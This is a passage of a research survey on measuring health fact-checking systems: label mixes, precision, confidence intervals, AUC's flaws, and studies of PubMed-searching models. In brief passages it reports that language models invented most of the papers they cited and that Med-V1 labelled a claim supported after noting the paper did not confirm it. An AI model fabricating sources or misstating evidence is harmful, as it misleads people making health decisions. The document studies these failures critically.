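In 2022 the organisers of the TREC health track added a task in which teams only had to predict the answers to the 50 questions. Half the answers were "yes" and half were "no". Each prediction consisted of a yes or no and a score from 0 (no) to 1 (yes) (TREC, 2022). Four groups submitted 29 runs, each a complete set of answers. The table gives six of the results that Clarke and colleagues reported, with descriptions based on NIST's *Runs*. The official measure was AUC, which is explained below.

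| Run | How it answers | Accuracy | TPR | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WatS-AP-Manual | A person judges Google results | 94% | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.940 |
| gpt3b | GPT-3, with questions from 2021 as examples | 86% | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.954 |
| citius.se_gpt | "Yes" only if GPT-3 and the top search result both give "yes" | 80% | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.816 |
| WatS-AP-MT5-L1 | A statistical "trust model" with reranked search results | 70% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.864 |
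| webis-longck-dis | A claim-checking model reads 1,000 PubMed abstracts | 64% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.790 |
| webis-goo-boolq-abs | A question-answering model reads up to 20 PubMed abstracts | 52% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.653 |

GPT-3 is an old OpenAI model, so these results are weak evidence of what current systems can do. They are still useful because the organisers published both rates for every run.

The run gpt3b answered "yes" to 19 of the 25 questions where that was right and to one of the 25 where it was wrong. The run webis-goo-boolq-abs answered "yes" to 49 of the 50 questions. In *Webis at TREC 2022*, Bondarenko, Fröbe and colleagues (2022) explain that for this second run they searched PubMed through Google, had a model score each abstract between 0 and 1 for how strongly it favoured "yes", and answered "yes" when the average score was above 0.5.

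Averaging probably produced so many "yes" answers because published papers tend to reach positive conclusions. In *Understanding and mitigating bias in online health search*, annotators read 1,778 PubMed papers on 170 treatment questions, and 68% of the papers concluded that the treatment could be effective. Most of the questions were about treatments that were ineffective or unproven.

The next table applies the two formulas to both runs, using the label mixes of four test sets.

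| Label mix | Share supported | gpt3b: accuracy | webis: accuracy | gpt3b: "supported" verdicts that are right | webis: "supported" verdicts that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TREC 2022 | 50% | 86% | 52% | 95% | 51% |
| TREC-Health | 54% | 85% | 56% | 96% | 55% |
| HealthFC-2 | 62% | 84% | 63% | 97% | 63% |
| BioASQ-7b | 82% | 80% | 83% | 99% | 83% |

With BioASQ-7b's mix, the webis run, which nearly always answers "yes", is more accurate than gpt3b. Its accuracy is 0.824 × 1.00 + 0.176 × 0.04 = 0.831, compared with 0.824 × 0.76 + 0.176 × 0.96 = 0.795 for gpt3b. The two are equally accurate when 79% of the claims are supported, and the webis run is more accurate above that share.

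It doesn't become more informative, though. For a user who knew that 82.4% of the claims were true, its "supported" verdict would raise the chance that a claim was true to 83.0%. Its multiplier is 1.00 / 0.96, or 1.04, while gpt3b's is 0.76 / 0.04, or 19.

The change of mix also makes gpt3b's "no" answers less reliable, which the table doesn't show. On the even split, 24 of its 30 "no" answers were right (80%). With BioASQ-7b's mix, only 46% would be, because a much larger share of the claims would be true and gpt3b wrongly rejects some true claims. A system's "refuted" verdicts can therefore be wrong more often than not even when its "supported" verdicts are very reliable.

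### Adding the unsettled claims

With HealthFC's full mix (27% supported, 17% refuted and 56% unsettled), the precision of a yes/no system also depends on how it answers the unsettled claims. Let *s*, *r* and *u* be the shares of supported, refuted and unsettled claims, and let *y* be the share of unsettled claims that the system calls "supported". Then:

precision = *s* × TPR / (*s* × TPR + *r* × FPR + *u* × *y*)

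With gpt3b's rates, a system would label about 154 of HealthFC's 202 supported claims and 5 of its 125 refuted claims "supported". How many other claims it would label "supported" depends on *y*, which can't be estimated from TREC's questions. The values in this table are illustrative, not measured.

| Share of unsettled claims called "supported" | Number of such claims (of 423) | "Supported" verdicts that are right | Accuracy on all 750 claims |
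|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4%, as for refuted claims | 17 | 88% | 36% |
| One fifth | 85 | 63% | 36% |
| Half | 212 | 41% | 36% |
| All | 423 | 26% | 36% |

Accuracy is the same in every row because a yes/no system gets every unsettled claim wrong, whichever answer it gives. Accuracy on HealthFC-3 therefore doesn't show whether such a system's "supported" verdicts are usually right or usually wrong. Even a system that made no mistakes on the settled claims would reach only 44%.

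The webis run would presumably label nearly all the unsettled claims "supported" too. About 27% of its "supported" verdicts would then be right, which is the share of supported claims in the set.

The first row is more plausible than it looks. In TREC, gpt3b rejected 24 of the 25 "no" questions, but these include treatments that probably nobody has tested, such as WD-40 for arthritis, which is easy to reject on common sense. Cat's claw, which has favourable results in animals and a few poor trials, is more typical of unsettled claims and gives a system much more reason to answer "yes".

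*y* also depends on how a system's inconclusive answers are handled. The team behind the run citius.gpt-3 sorted GPT-3's replies into "yes", "no" and "inconclusive" and, according to NIST, submitted the inconclusive ones as "no". On unsettled claims this rule would keep *y* down, but the system would also be telling users that an unproven treatment has failed. Bondarenko and colleagues consider a false "yes" the most harmful error in health questions, and by that standard the rule is sensible.

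### Measured rates for unsettled claims

*Understanding and mitigating bias in online health search* has results for all three kinds of claim. Physicians read Cochrane reviews and labelled treatments effective, ineffective or inconclusive. The researchers then compared several ways of predicting these labels, including a majority vote over the PubMed papers that a search returned for each treatment and a random forest, a statistical classifier that also used the papers' age, their citations and the standing of their journals. People recruited online answered a smaller set of questions using a search engine of their choice.

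The last column of the table recalculates precision for HealthFC's mix from the counts in the other three.

| Method | Effective treatments called effective | Ineffective treatments called effective | Inconclusive treatments called effective | "Effective" verdicts that would be right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 64 of 70 | 14 of 30 | 42 of 70 | 37% |
| Random forest | 54 of 70 | 4 of 30 | 12 of 70 | 64% |
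| People with a search engine | 116 of 189 | 56 of 194 | 60 of 157 | 39% |

The results are close to the two illustrations for gpt3b, 41% and 63%. The measured *y* is 60% for the majority vote, 17% for the random forest and 38% for the people, so one fifth and one half are reasonable guesses.

If anything, these figures overstate how well the methods work. All three methods could answer "inconclusive", and a system limited to yes and no would have to turn some of those answers into "yes". The researchers also removed 24 treatments for which no retrieved paper had reached the physicians' conclusion, and these would have been the hardest cases. People rather than software read the papers and recorded what each one concluded.

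Systems that search the open web find pages that make unproven treatments seem almost as likely to work as effective ones. In *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, White and Horvitz asked judges to read pages that Bing had returned for treatment questions and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely each page made it seem that the treatment works. Across the top eight results, the average was 68 for treatments that help, 66 for those with inconclusive evidence and 57 for those that don't help. A system that follows the pages it finds would call unsettled claims "supported" almost as often as true ones.

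### Whether the error rates stay the same

All these calculations assume that a system's error rates on supported, refuted and unsettled claims stay the same when the mix changes. That would hold if someone drew more of the "yes" questions from TREC's set, but it is doubtful when the new mix comes with new questions.

The 2021 and 2022 TREC question sets are both evenly split, so if error rates depended only on the system, accuracy would be about the same on both. As described earlier, GPT-4 scored 88% on one and 68% on the other, a gap that is unlikely to be chance with 50 questions in each set. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues also found that the models' ranking changed, even though the label mix did not. Llama 3 was significantly better than GPT-4 on the 2021 questions and worse on the 2022 ones.

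A model's error rates also depend on its prompt. On the 2022 questions, ChatGPT's accuracy was 76% with the bare question and 90% with the "expert" prompt, which steered it towards reputable sources. A company that rewrites its prompt therefore has to measure both error rates again.

A system's error rates also depend on the evidence it is given. In *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear*, Zuccon and Koopman (2023) asked ChatGPT the 100 questions from the same two years. It answered 80% correctly, with similar error rates for "yes" and "no". For 35 of the 2021 questions, they then added a web page to the prompt, using up to three pages that favoured the treatment and up to three that advised against it. Accuracy was 63%. The 2021 questions are harder, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but about half of the wrong answers were to questions that ChatGPT had got right without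 the page. They chose pages on both sides regardless of the correct answer, which is a harsher test than most searches. Still, false claims that many web pages support could push a system's false positive rate well above the rate measured on less popular claims.

The 80% calculated for gpt3b is what it would score if BioASQ-7b consisted of TREC questions in different proportions. It is not a forecast of gpt3b's score on the real BioASQ questions, because those are written by biomedical experts and differ from TREC's in more than their mix. A forecast requires rates measured on claims that resemble the ones users will ask about, with only the proportions adjusted.

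### What 25 questions can establish

Each rate in the TREC example is based on 25 questions. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, which works acceptably for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. Each interval is roughly the range of true rates compatible with the observed count.

| Run | Rate | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| gpt3b | TPR | 19 of 25 | 57% to 89% |
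| gpt3b | FPR | 1 of 25 | 1% to 20% |
| webis-goo-boolq-abs | TPR | 25 of 25 | 87% to 100% |
| webis-goo-boolq-abs | FPR | 24 of 25 | 80% to 99% |

The gpt3b run is clearly better on TREC's own mix. It got 43 of 50 questions right and the webis run got 26, and the intervals for the two accuracies, 74% to 93% and 39% to 65%, don't overlap. The reversal with BioASQ-7b's mix is much less certain, because the runs are less than four points apart there and gpt3b would have stayed ahead if it had answered two more of the "yes" questions correctly. The example shows that a change of mix can reverse a ranking, but not that these two systems would change places on real BioASQ questions.

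Precision depends heavily on the false positive rate, which is uncertain. If gpt3b's true rate were 20% instead of 4%, the share of its "supported" verdicts that are right on an even split would fall from 95% to 79%, and its multiplier would fall from 19 to about 4. One more wrong "yes" among the 25 would have halved the multiplier.

The same uncertainty matters much less with HealthFC's mix. Suppose the system calls one fifth of the unsettled claims "supported" (*y* = 0.2). Raising the false positive rate from 4% to 20% then lowers precision from 63% to 58%. Keeping that rate at 4% and raising *y* to one half lowers precision to 41%. Anyone with a limited budget for testing a yes/no system would therefore learn more by trying it on unsettled claims than by adding refuted ones.

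Narrowing the interval around a true positive rate of about 76% to five percentage points either way requires roughly 280 supported claims, and HealthFC contains fewer of them than that. The intervals also reflect only chance in which questions were sampled, so they do not account for users who ask different kinds of questions.

### What accuracy, macro F1 and AUC each hide

| Score | gpt3b, even split | webis, even split | gpt3b, BioASQ-7b's mix | webis, BioASQ-7b's mix |
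|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 86% | 52% | 80% | 83% |
| Macro F1 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| AUC | 0.954 | 0.653 | 0.954 | 0.653 |

Accuracy hides how much of a score comes from the label mix, which is why the webis run leads with BioASQ-7b's.

Macro F1 ranks the two runs correctly with both mixes, because the webis run's F1 for "refuted" is only 0.08. But the scores still depend on the mix. From the even split to BioASQ-7b's, gpt3b loses 12 points and the webis run gains 11 or 12. Macro F1 also doesn't show which kind of mistake a system makes more often. On an even split, a system with gpt3b's two error rates swapped (a true positive rate of 0.96 and a false positive rate of 0.24) would have the same accuracy and macro F1 as gpt3b, but it would call six of the 25 false claims "supported" instead of one.

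AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because AUC compares "yes" questions with "no" questions, it doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

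However, AUC does not depend on the cut-off the system uses. The run WatS-AP-MT5-L1 had an AUC of 0.864, the sixth best, yet it answered "yes" to 15 of the 25 questions whose correct answer was "no". Its scores put most true claims above most false ones, but the cut-off was too low to separate them. A higher cut-off might make the system useful, but users would see the verdicts it gives with the current one.

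Finely graded scores raise AUC without changing a single verdict. The run gpt3a had an AUC of 0.952. Its makers also submitted a version, gpt3a_fc, with every score rounded to 0 or 1. The answers were identical, and AUC fell to 0.860. When all scores are 0 or 1, the formula reduces to:

AUC = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

This is the same as accuracy on an even split. It explains why gpt3b came first in the official ranking with seven mistakes, while the person who judged Google results came third with only three mistakes. That run's AUC of 0.940 is what the formula gives for its answers.

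None of these three scores includes *y* or can replace the two rates. A reader who has TPR, FPR and the number of questions used to measure each can calculate accuracy and macro F1 for any mix of settled claims. An AUC doesn't give a reader enough information to recover the rates.

### What people actually ask

The best evidence on the mix of claims that consumers bring comes from old search logs. White and Horvitz used questions that Bing users in the United States typed between July and September 2013, such as "does melatonin work for jet lag" and "does yoga help epilepsy". They kept questions that named the treatment and the condition from the title of a Cochrane review, in that order, and had crowdworkers check that each question and its review were about the same thing. This left 1,342 different questions, matched to 268 reviews. Two researchers had read the summary of each review and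 labelled 45.5% "helps", 26.9% "does not help" and 25.0% "inconclusive". They disagreed on the rest.

The physicians in *Understanding and mitigating bias in online health search* labelled mostly the same searches but arrived at a different mix. They called 112 of 234 treatments effective, 38 ineffective and 84 inconclusive, so 36% were unsettled instead of 25%. Some of the difference comes from adding a few questions and removing others, but some is probably judgment. About half of the "helps" labels in the Bing study were really "might help", and a stricter reader could call some of those inconclusive.

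The table shows how a system with gpt3b's rates would score on these mixes. The Bing shares leave out the reviews on which the researchers disagreed.

| Label mix | Supported | Refuted | Unsettled | "Supported" verdicts right if *y* is one fifth | If *y* is one half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bing searches, researchers' labels | 46.7% | 27.6% | 25.7% | 85% | 72% |
| Mostly the same searches, physicians' labels | 47.9% | 16.2% | 35.9% | 82% | 66% |
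| HealthFC | 26.9% | 16.7% | 56.4% | 63% | 41% |

The Bing figures very likely understate the share of unsettled claims, because a question counted only if Cochrane had reviewed the treatment, which excluded products that nobody has studied. The shares are also percentages of reviews rather than searches, so a question that thousands of people typed has the same weight as one that five people typed. HealthFC probably overstates the share of unsettled claims, since people write to fact-checkers when they are unsure.

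A Russian search log gives an idea of what matching with Cochrane reviews removes. In *Misbeliefs and Biases in Health-Related Searches*, Bondarenko, Shirshakova and colleagues (2021) examined 1.5 billion questions people asked Yandex in 2012. About 71 million mentioned a disease, symptom or condition, and 1.2 million of those also mentioned a medicinal plant or another alternative remedy. The researchers picked 15 frequent pairings of condition and remedy by hand, looked for studies and asked a medical professional to assess the evidence. They answered eight of the questions "no" and seven "yes".

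At least five of the eight "no" answers reflect a lack of evidence rather than evidence against the remedy. For milk thistle against hepatitis and garlic against thrush, the stated reason is "not enough evidence". For aloe against a runny nose, it is a lack of robust studies, and for two other remedies the researchers found no evidence. Medizin Transparent's reviewers would probably have called all five unsettled. The full set of questions also appears to be the 15 Yandex questions in TREC-Health, which have the same numbers of "yes" and "no" answers and include the question about aloe. If so, TREC-Health contains unsettled claims labelled "no".

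Many health questions aren't claims. The most frequent one in the Yandex log was "What is a vaginal thrush?", followed by one about dreams of pregnancy and one about getting rid of pimples. Among the questions that paired a condition with a remedy, some asked whether the remedy works and others asked how to take it, as in "How to drink milk thistle to cure hepatitis?" People who ask how to take a remedy have already accepted that it works. A fact-checker that only handles yes/no questions won't check that belief, and a label mix based on yes/no questions leaves it out.

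Both logs are more than a decade old and come from search engines. People may ask chatbots longer and more personal questions, and the share of unsettled claims may differ too. Until a company measures the mix of claims from its own users, it is safer to calculate precision for several mixes, including one in which a quarter of the claims are unsettled and one in which more than half are.

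## How systems that search the medical literature handle false and unsettled claims

Systems that search PubMed usually label true claims "supported", but they also label many false ones that way. A 2024 experiment shows that giving them more papers can make this worse.

### Voting over 20.6 million abstracts

In their PubMed study, Vladika and Matthes varied only the search and kept the model that reads the evidence the same. They passed between one and 100 of the top-ranked abstracts to DeBERTa, which had no training on the test questions, and took a majority vote. Neutral abstracts were not counted in the two-label tests, and a tie counted as "refuted". Newer systems have replaced most of these components, but few studies isolate the effect of the search so clearly.

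On HealthFC-2, macro F1 fell from 62.9 with one abstract to 44.6 with 100. Vladika and Matthes don't report results for each label, but their averages for precision, recall and F1 are enough to work out the approximate counts:

| Abstracts read | Macro F1 | Supported claims called "supported" (of 202) | Refuted claims called "supported" (of 125) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 62.9 | 153 | 63 |
| 5 | 55.2 | 190 | 98 |
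| 10 | 53.1 | 191 | 102 |
| 20 | 50.5 | 191 | 106 |
| 50 | 47.6 | 193 | 111 |
| 100 | 44.6 | 192 | 115 |

The last row uses only precision and F1 because the published recall of 44.6 can't be right. With two labels, average recall can't be below 50 when average precision is above 50. The published recall matches the F1 beside it, so it is presumably a copying error.

With 100 abstracts, the system labelled 95% of the supported claims and 92% of the refuted ones "supported". For 115 of the 125 refuted claims, DeBERTa classified more abstracts as supporting the claim than as refuting it. On TREC-Health, the number of refuted claims labelled "supported" also rose, from 27 of 52 with one abstract to 42 with 100. But on BioASQ-7b, the number was highest with one abstract, at about 108 of 131, and lowest with five, at about 76.

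The tie rule probably explains part of the good result for a single abstract, since the system labels a question with no votes "refuted". With 100 abstracts, a question nearly always gets at least one vote, so this default rarely applies. On HealthFC-3, where a neutral abstract leads to NEI instead, macro F1 changed little, from 40.1 to 37.6. But the rule doesn't explain BioASQ-7b, where the system called 97% of the true claims "supported" after one abstract, so it can't have used the default often.

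Vladika and Matthes also filtered the abstracts by publication date and citation count. On HealthFC-2, macro F1 was 58.7 with papers from 2020 onwards and 50.0 with papers from 1980 onwards. It was 59.1 with papers cited at least 100 times and 53.1 with no minimum. They conclude that recent and highly cited papers give more reliable answers. Abstracts that led to a correct verdict were about three years newer on average than those that led to an incorrect one, but publication dates within each group had standard deviations of eight to ten years.

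The filters may also have helped by removing votes. With papers from 2020 onwards, the system labelled only about 43 refuted claims "supported", but it also labelled only about 111 of the 202 supported claims correctly. Both results would follow if many questions had no votes left and defaulted to "refuted". Neither filter did as well as reading one unfiltered abstract. Replacing each old abstract with a newer one would keep the number of votes the same and show whether recency itself matters.

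Excluding older studies clearly helps with some questions. When Vladika and Matthes asked whether ginkgo relieves tinnitus, one abstract from 1998 described ginkgo as an extract used to alleviate several symptoms, including tinnitus. DeBERTa classified it as support. An abstract from 2018, based on three systematic reviews, concluded that ginkgo probably doesn't make tinnitus less severe, which matches the experts' verdict of "refuted". A date filter would have removed the older abstract, but that abstract would be poor evidence even if it were new, since people using ginkgo for tinnitus doesn't mean that it works.

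### Why a search favours "supported"

One likely reason is publication bias, meaning that trials with favourable results are more likely to reach a journal. Suppose researchers run ten small trials of a useless treatment, and three show a benefit through chance or poor methods. If journals publish those three but only two of the other seven, a system that counts papers finds three in favour and two against. It can't correct for the missing five because they aren't in the literature it searches.

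The evidence that this affects automated systems is indirect. In the study of 170 treatment questions described earlier, most of the PubMed papers were favourable, although most of the treatments were not known to work. Publication bias would produce that result, but so would badly designed trials or overly positive conclusions. Separating these causes would require comparing the published papers with unpublished trials, which none of the retrieval experiments described here does.

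Reading only abstracts may add to the problem. Most systems do this because the full text of many papers isn't freely available. Researchers choose which results go in the abstract and can emphasise a benefit that looks less impressive in the full paper. The 1998 ginkgo abstract fits this explanation, but it is only one example. Comparing the same system's results on abstracts and on full papers would measure the effect.

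A search also matches papers to the claim's own words. BM25 treats "ginkgo relieves tinnitus" and "ginkgo does not relieve tinnitus" as almost the same text, so the ranking itself doesn't favour either side. But papers rank higher if they mention the treatment and the condition together, and people probably write such papers more often when they think the treatment might work.

A search can also return evidence about a different condition because it shares words with the question. Vladika and Matthes give the example of whether doctors should use dexamethasone, a steroid, for bleeding in the brain. The third abstract in the results was about brain abscesses and reported that patients given the drug were no more likely to die. DeBERTa classified this abstract as support for using the drug to treat bleeding.

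The training data for Med-V1, a pair of small models for checking claims against papers, gives a rough measure of how much search favours abstracts that agree with a claim. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, had a language model write two claims from each of a million abstracts, one that the abstract should support and one that it should refute. They then retrieved the ten closest PubMed abstracts for each claim and had language models judge each pair of claim and abstract. If the search favoured neither side, agreement and contradiction should be about equally common, but in the final 1.5 million pairs, 38.3% of abstracts agreed with the claim and 25.3% contradicted it.

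That gap is consistent with a search that favours "supported", but other factors may also have affected it. Jin and colleagues kept only claims with mixed evidence and pairs on which the models largely agreed, and either filter could have changed the balance. Also, some claims written to be false may be true according to other papers.

Finally, the voting rule can exclude the most careful evidence. The second abstract on dexamethasone was from a review that found no evidence of benefit or harm and rated the estimates as very uncertain. DeBERTa correctly labelled it NEI, so a two-label test did not count it, but did count the irrelevant paper on abscesses. The first abstract described a small trial that had "not shown a clear beneficial effect", which DeBERTa counted as a refutation. The resulting tie produced the correct verdict, "refuted", but for poor reasons. For an unsettled treatment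 such as cat's claw, the same rule would ignore the reviews that found the evidence inadequate and count the small favourable studies.

### Whether a search helps newer models

In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (August 2026), Deka and Singh tested language models with and without PubMed abstracts. Their test set has 1,752 claims: 851 supported, 495 refuted and 406 NEI, which they call "unaddressed". More than half come from PubHealth and only 73 from HealthFC. A program rewrote each claim as a PubMed query, and a second model ranked the results. Deka and Singh saved the abstracts so that every model read the same ones.

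The search didn't help overall. Across all completed runs, average macro F1 was 0.394 without it and 0.385 with it, while accuracy rose from 40.8% to 42.3%. These averages cover slightly different sets of runs. Of the ten models that completed the test both ways with the simplest prompt, eight had a lower macro F1 with the search and two barely changed. All ten are open models with 2 to 35 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Always answering "supported" would have been right on 48.6% of the claims, a higher accuracy than any of these models reached without extra training.

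Deka and Singh don't publish scores for each label, but one of the smallest models, Qwen3.5-2B, clearly shifted towards "supported" when given abstracts. Its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.3%, while its average recall over the three labels stayed at 36%. This can happen only if recall rose on supported claims, the largest group, and fell on the others. The larger models show no such pattern.

The effect also depended on where the claims came from. The next table gives average macro F1 for three runs in which language models returned only a verdict.

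| Source | Test claims | Without abstracts | With abstracts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PubMedQA | 105 | 0.118 | 0.502 |
| SciFact | 90 | 0.291 | 0.486 |
| HealthFC | 73 | 0.335 | 0.471 |
| HealthVer | 510 | 0.453 | 0.408 |
| PubHealth | 974 | 0.257 | 0.224 |

The gain on PubMedQA is partly artificial. Its questions come from the titles of PubMed papers, and the search found the original paper for 89.5% of them. A patient's question rarely matches a title so closely. PubHealth has the opposite problem, because many of its claims are about news events that medical papers don't cover. One claim was that a "Deep State" plot caused a train crash involving members of Congress. A model correctly rejected it without abstracts but switched to NEI when given some.

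On HealthFC, the abstracts improved the language models' verdicts but had mixed effects on three biomedical classifiers that Deka and Singh had trained on similar claims. For those classifiers, the abstracts changed a correct verdict to a wrong one in 39% of cases and a wrong verdict to a correct one in 22%. Both results are imprecise because they are based on only 73 claims.

Deka and Singh suggest searching only when PubMed is likely to hold the answer. In a simulation, they used the abstracts only for the datasets where searching had helped the classifiers, which raised the language models' average macro F1 from 0.331 to 0.381. They chose those datasets using results from the test itself, so a real system would probably gain less.

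Some systems never show users an unsettled verdict. The prompt in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) requires separate lists of supporting and refuting papers. The output can state that the search found neither kind, but the final verdict must still be "supported" or "refuted".

*SciClaims* (Ortega and Gómez-Pérez, 2025) describes a system that can return NEI but hides those results from users. How often it gives a firm verdict depends heavily on the model used to check claims. Given the same sentences, the system's language model returned "supported" or "refuted" 61.2% of the time, compared with 4.8% for an older verifier. Another language model judged 60% of the system's verdicts and 55% of the older verifier's to be correct. The two are similarly accurate by that measure, but the system's language model would give users about 13 times as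 many firm verdicts.

### Rejecting claims that lack support

In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models about 17 hypotheses on the causes of disease, including that poor circulation in the leg veins causes chronic foot ulcers. The hypotheses came from hospital records of people with diabetes, and four clinicians had judged 11 supported and six unsupported.

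Most of the models recognised all 11 supported hypotheses but rejected only one to three of the other six. Always answering "yes" would have scored 11 out of 17, and most models scored 12. GPT-4o was the exception, with a recall of 0.54 on the supported hypotheses, but its figures are inconsistent. The study lists 46 papers that GPT-4o cited to support its "yes" answers, at three per answer, which implies at least 16 "yes" answers, more than a recall of 0.54 allows.

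The prompt probably made the models look more biased than they are. Ahmed and colleagues told each model to imagine it was a researcher "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis" and then asked whether such evidence existed. A neutral question might produce more rejections. The study also included only six unsupported hypotheses, so a single answer changes the rejection rate by 17 percentage points. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have replaced, so the study is weak evidence about current systems.

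Ahmed and colleagues then checked the papers cited in support of the "yes" answers. Only 103 of the 369 existed, and 67 of those supported the hypothesis. Several models apparently answered from memory instead of searching. The researchers concluded this from asking the models, which is unreliable, but models that don't search would also be expected to invent references.

### Counting papers instead of trials

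A large clinical trial often leads to several papers. The first reports the main result, and later ones may cover side effects, particular groups of patients or a longer follow-up. The Cochrane Handbook tells reviewers to link these papers and treat them as one study. A system that counts papers can count the same trial several times. In the earlier example of the useless treatment, two papers from each favourable trial would turn a vote of three to two into six to two.

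Krishna, Harit and colleagues tested whether language models make this mistake in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026). One of the claims they used is that erenumab, a migraine drug, reduces the frequency of attacks. They gave GPT-5.5 the main report of the STRIVE trial, then added either a later analysis of the same trial or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

When asked directly which addition came from an independent trial, GPT-5.5 picked ARISE in all ten attempts. But when asked in five separate sessions to weigh the evidence for the claim, it marked the later STRIVE paper as independent support every time. The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney drug.

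GPT-5.5 handled the other kinds of evidence well, a clear improvement on a system that counts an abscess study as evidence about bleeding. It never counted an exact repeat as new support, and it ignored favourable results from the wrong group of patients. When a trial of high-dose vitamin D reported more falls among older adults, it identified the conflict with earlier evidence that vitamin D prevents falls.

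The double counting seems fixable, at least for GPT-5.5. Krishna and colleagues supplied the trial identifiers and told the models to combine evidence by trial. On two further claims, GPT-5.5's mistakes fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still counted the independent trials. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, continued to make the mistake every time.

The study doesn't establish how common double counting is, because the researchers picked the 14 claims by hand and repeated each test on identical text. It also measured whether the model counted a paper as independent, not whether the model's final verdict was wrong. Double counting may not change the verdict on a well-established drug. It matters more for an unsettled claim based on one small trial, which can seem well confirmed when three papers report that same trial.

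### How well current models read the evidence

When a system already has the right abstract, small models now match much larger ones. Jin and colleagues tested Med-V1 on 14,274 pairs of claims and papers from five datasets, including SciFact, HealthVer and BioASQ. Averaged over the datasets, the two three-billion-parameter versions of Med-V1 were right on 72.8% and 73.2% of pairs. Frontier models, including GPT-5, scored between 71.7% and 73.6%. The researchers don't break these figures down by label, so the models could still differ in how often they wrongly label a claim "supported".

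Some of the remaining 27% aren't model errors. Two reviewers examined 200 of Med-V1's apparent errors and judged that in 139 the model's answer was acceptable or the claim was badly written. The reviewers could see the model's reasoning, which may have swayed them. In one genuine error, Med-V1 generated an explanation that a paper didn't directly confirm a claim about febrile seizures and epilepsy, then labeled the claim supported anyway.

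A model's refutations are hard to trust when real contradictions are rare. Jin and colleagues ran Med-V1 on 57,000 citations from clinical guidelines, and it flagged about 5% as contradicting the statement they were meant to support. Reviewers checked 100 of these and confirmed 32. Some of the false alarms arose because Med-V1 used only the abstract. More than half of the confirmed cases were about whether a treatment works. One guideline said that exercise before knee surgery improved physical function 12 weeks afterwards, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit. A fact-checker that relies on such a guideline could repeat the error even if its search worked perfectly.

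Combining several studies is harder than reading one abstract. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) tested frontier models on the same studies that expert reviewers had used. The models failed to reach the reviewers' conclusion in at least 37% of cases. Newer models may do better, but better searching can't fix this kind of error, because the models already had the reviewers' studies.

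More recent models are good at quoting sources but less good at quoting enough of the text to support what they say. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions based on four clinical guidelines and told them to back up every statement with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 provided one for 98.0% of its statements, but the quotation fully supported only 37.1% of them, according to a language model acting as judge. The figure for full support was 75.6% for GPT-5.4. In most of the other cases, the quotation supported part of the statement. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's statements with full support rose to 85.1%, so most of its statements did have a basis in the text.

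Every question in that study had an answer in the guidelines, so the study doesn't test false or unsettled claims. The OpenFC tests on HealthFC, described earlier, include such claims, but neither study measures how often a consumer chatbot with web search labels refuted or unsettled claims "supported". A company planning to rely on such a chatbot would have to measure that itself.

### Verdicts that go out of date

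Cochrane updates many of its reviews when new trials appear, and the conclusion sometimes changes. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) presents 512 questions whose verdicts changed in this way. The older verdicts were 152 supported, 123 refuted and 237 not enough information (NEI). The newest are 221 supported, 131 refuted and 160 NEI.

Every verdict in the set changed, so the types of change can be worked out from these totals. All 237 questions that used to be unsettled now have a firm answer, and the 160 that are now unsettled must all have had one before. The other 115 switched between supported and refuted. New research settled many open questions, but in almost a third of these cases it turned a verdict that had looked firm into an uncertain one.

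A language model assigned the verdicts from the text of the reviews, so some of the changes may reflect different wording rather than new evidence. The set also includes only questions whose verdict changed, so it can't be used to estimate how many of HealthFC's labels are wrong today. It does suggest that the labels could be wrong in any direction. For example, some claims labeled unsettled may now have an answer, and some labeled supported may now be unsettled.

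A model may retrieve a newer paper and still repeat the older answer. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tests for this with medical guidelines. In the main test, a model receives an old recommendation, the new evidence and the year of each, and must write the updated recommendation. Other tests withhold the new evidence, or both the evidence and the old recommendation. Comparing the results can show whether a model repeats old advice because it lacks the new evidence or despite having received it.

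### Answers that models may have memorised

HealthFC has been public since 2023, and Medizin Transparent's articles were online long before that. A language model trained later may have seen both the claims and their verdicts, so it could score well on the test and still fail on new questions. The near-perfect yes/no scores in recent BioASQ competitions could come from memorised answers or from general medical knowledge.

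Jin and colleagues checked their benchmark against their own training data for Med-V1 and found that 8.1% of the benchmark's papers appeared in both. Leaving out the affected pairs lowered the two models' average accuracy by 0.1 and 0.6 points, so the overlap had little effect on the results.

Deka and Singh found much more overlap. In their test set, 588 of the 1,752 claims had evidence that also appeared in the training set. When they removed 591 claims under a strict rule, average macro F1 fell by less than one point for language models trained on this data, almost two points for classifiers trained on it, and almost four points for language models used without that training. If the models had mainly been copying answers from the training set, the trained ones should have lost more. The removed claims may have been easier, or they may have been in the online text that the untrained models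 originally learned from. This kind of audit can't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't cover the web pages and books used to build the original models.

Ahmed and colleagues avoided the problem by using hypotheses that were not on the web when they ran their study. The models could still have learned the underlying medicine, since textbooks cover the complications of diabetes. The models' poor record on unsupported hypotheses fits the idea that high scores elsewhere depend partly on memory, but the leading prompt is at least as good an explanation.

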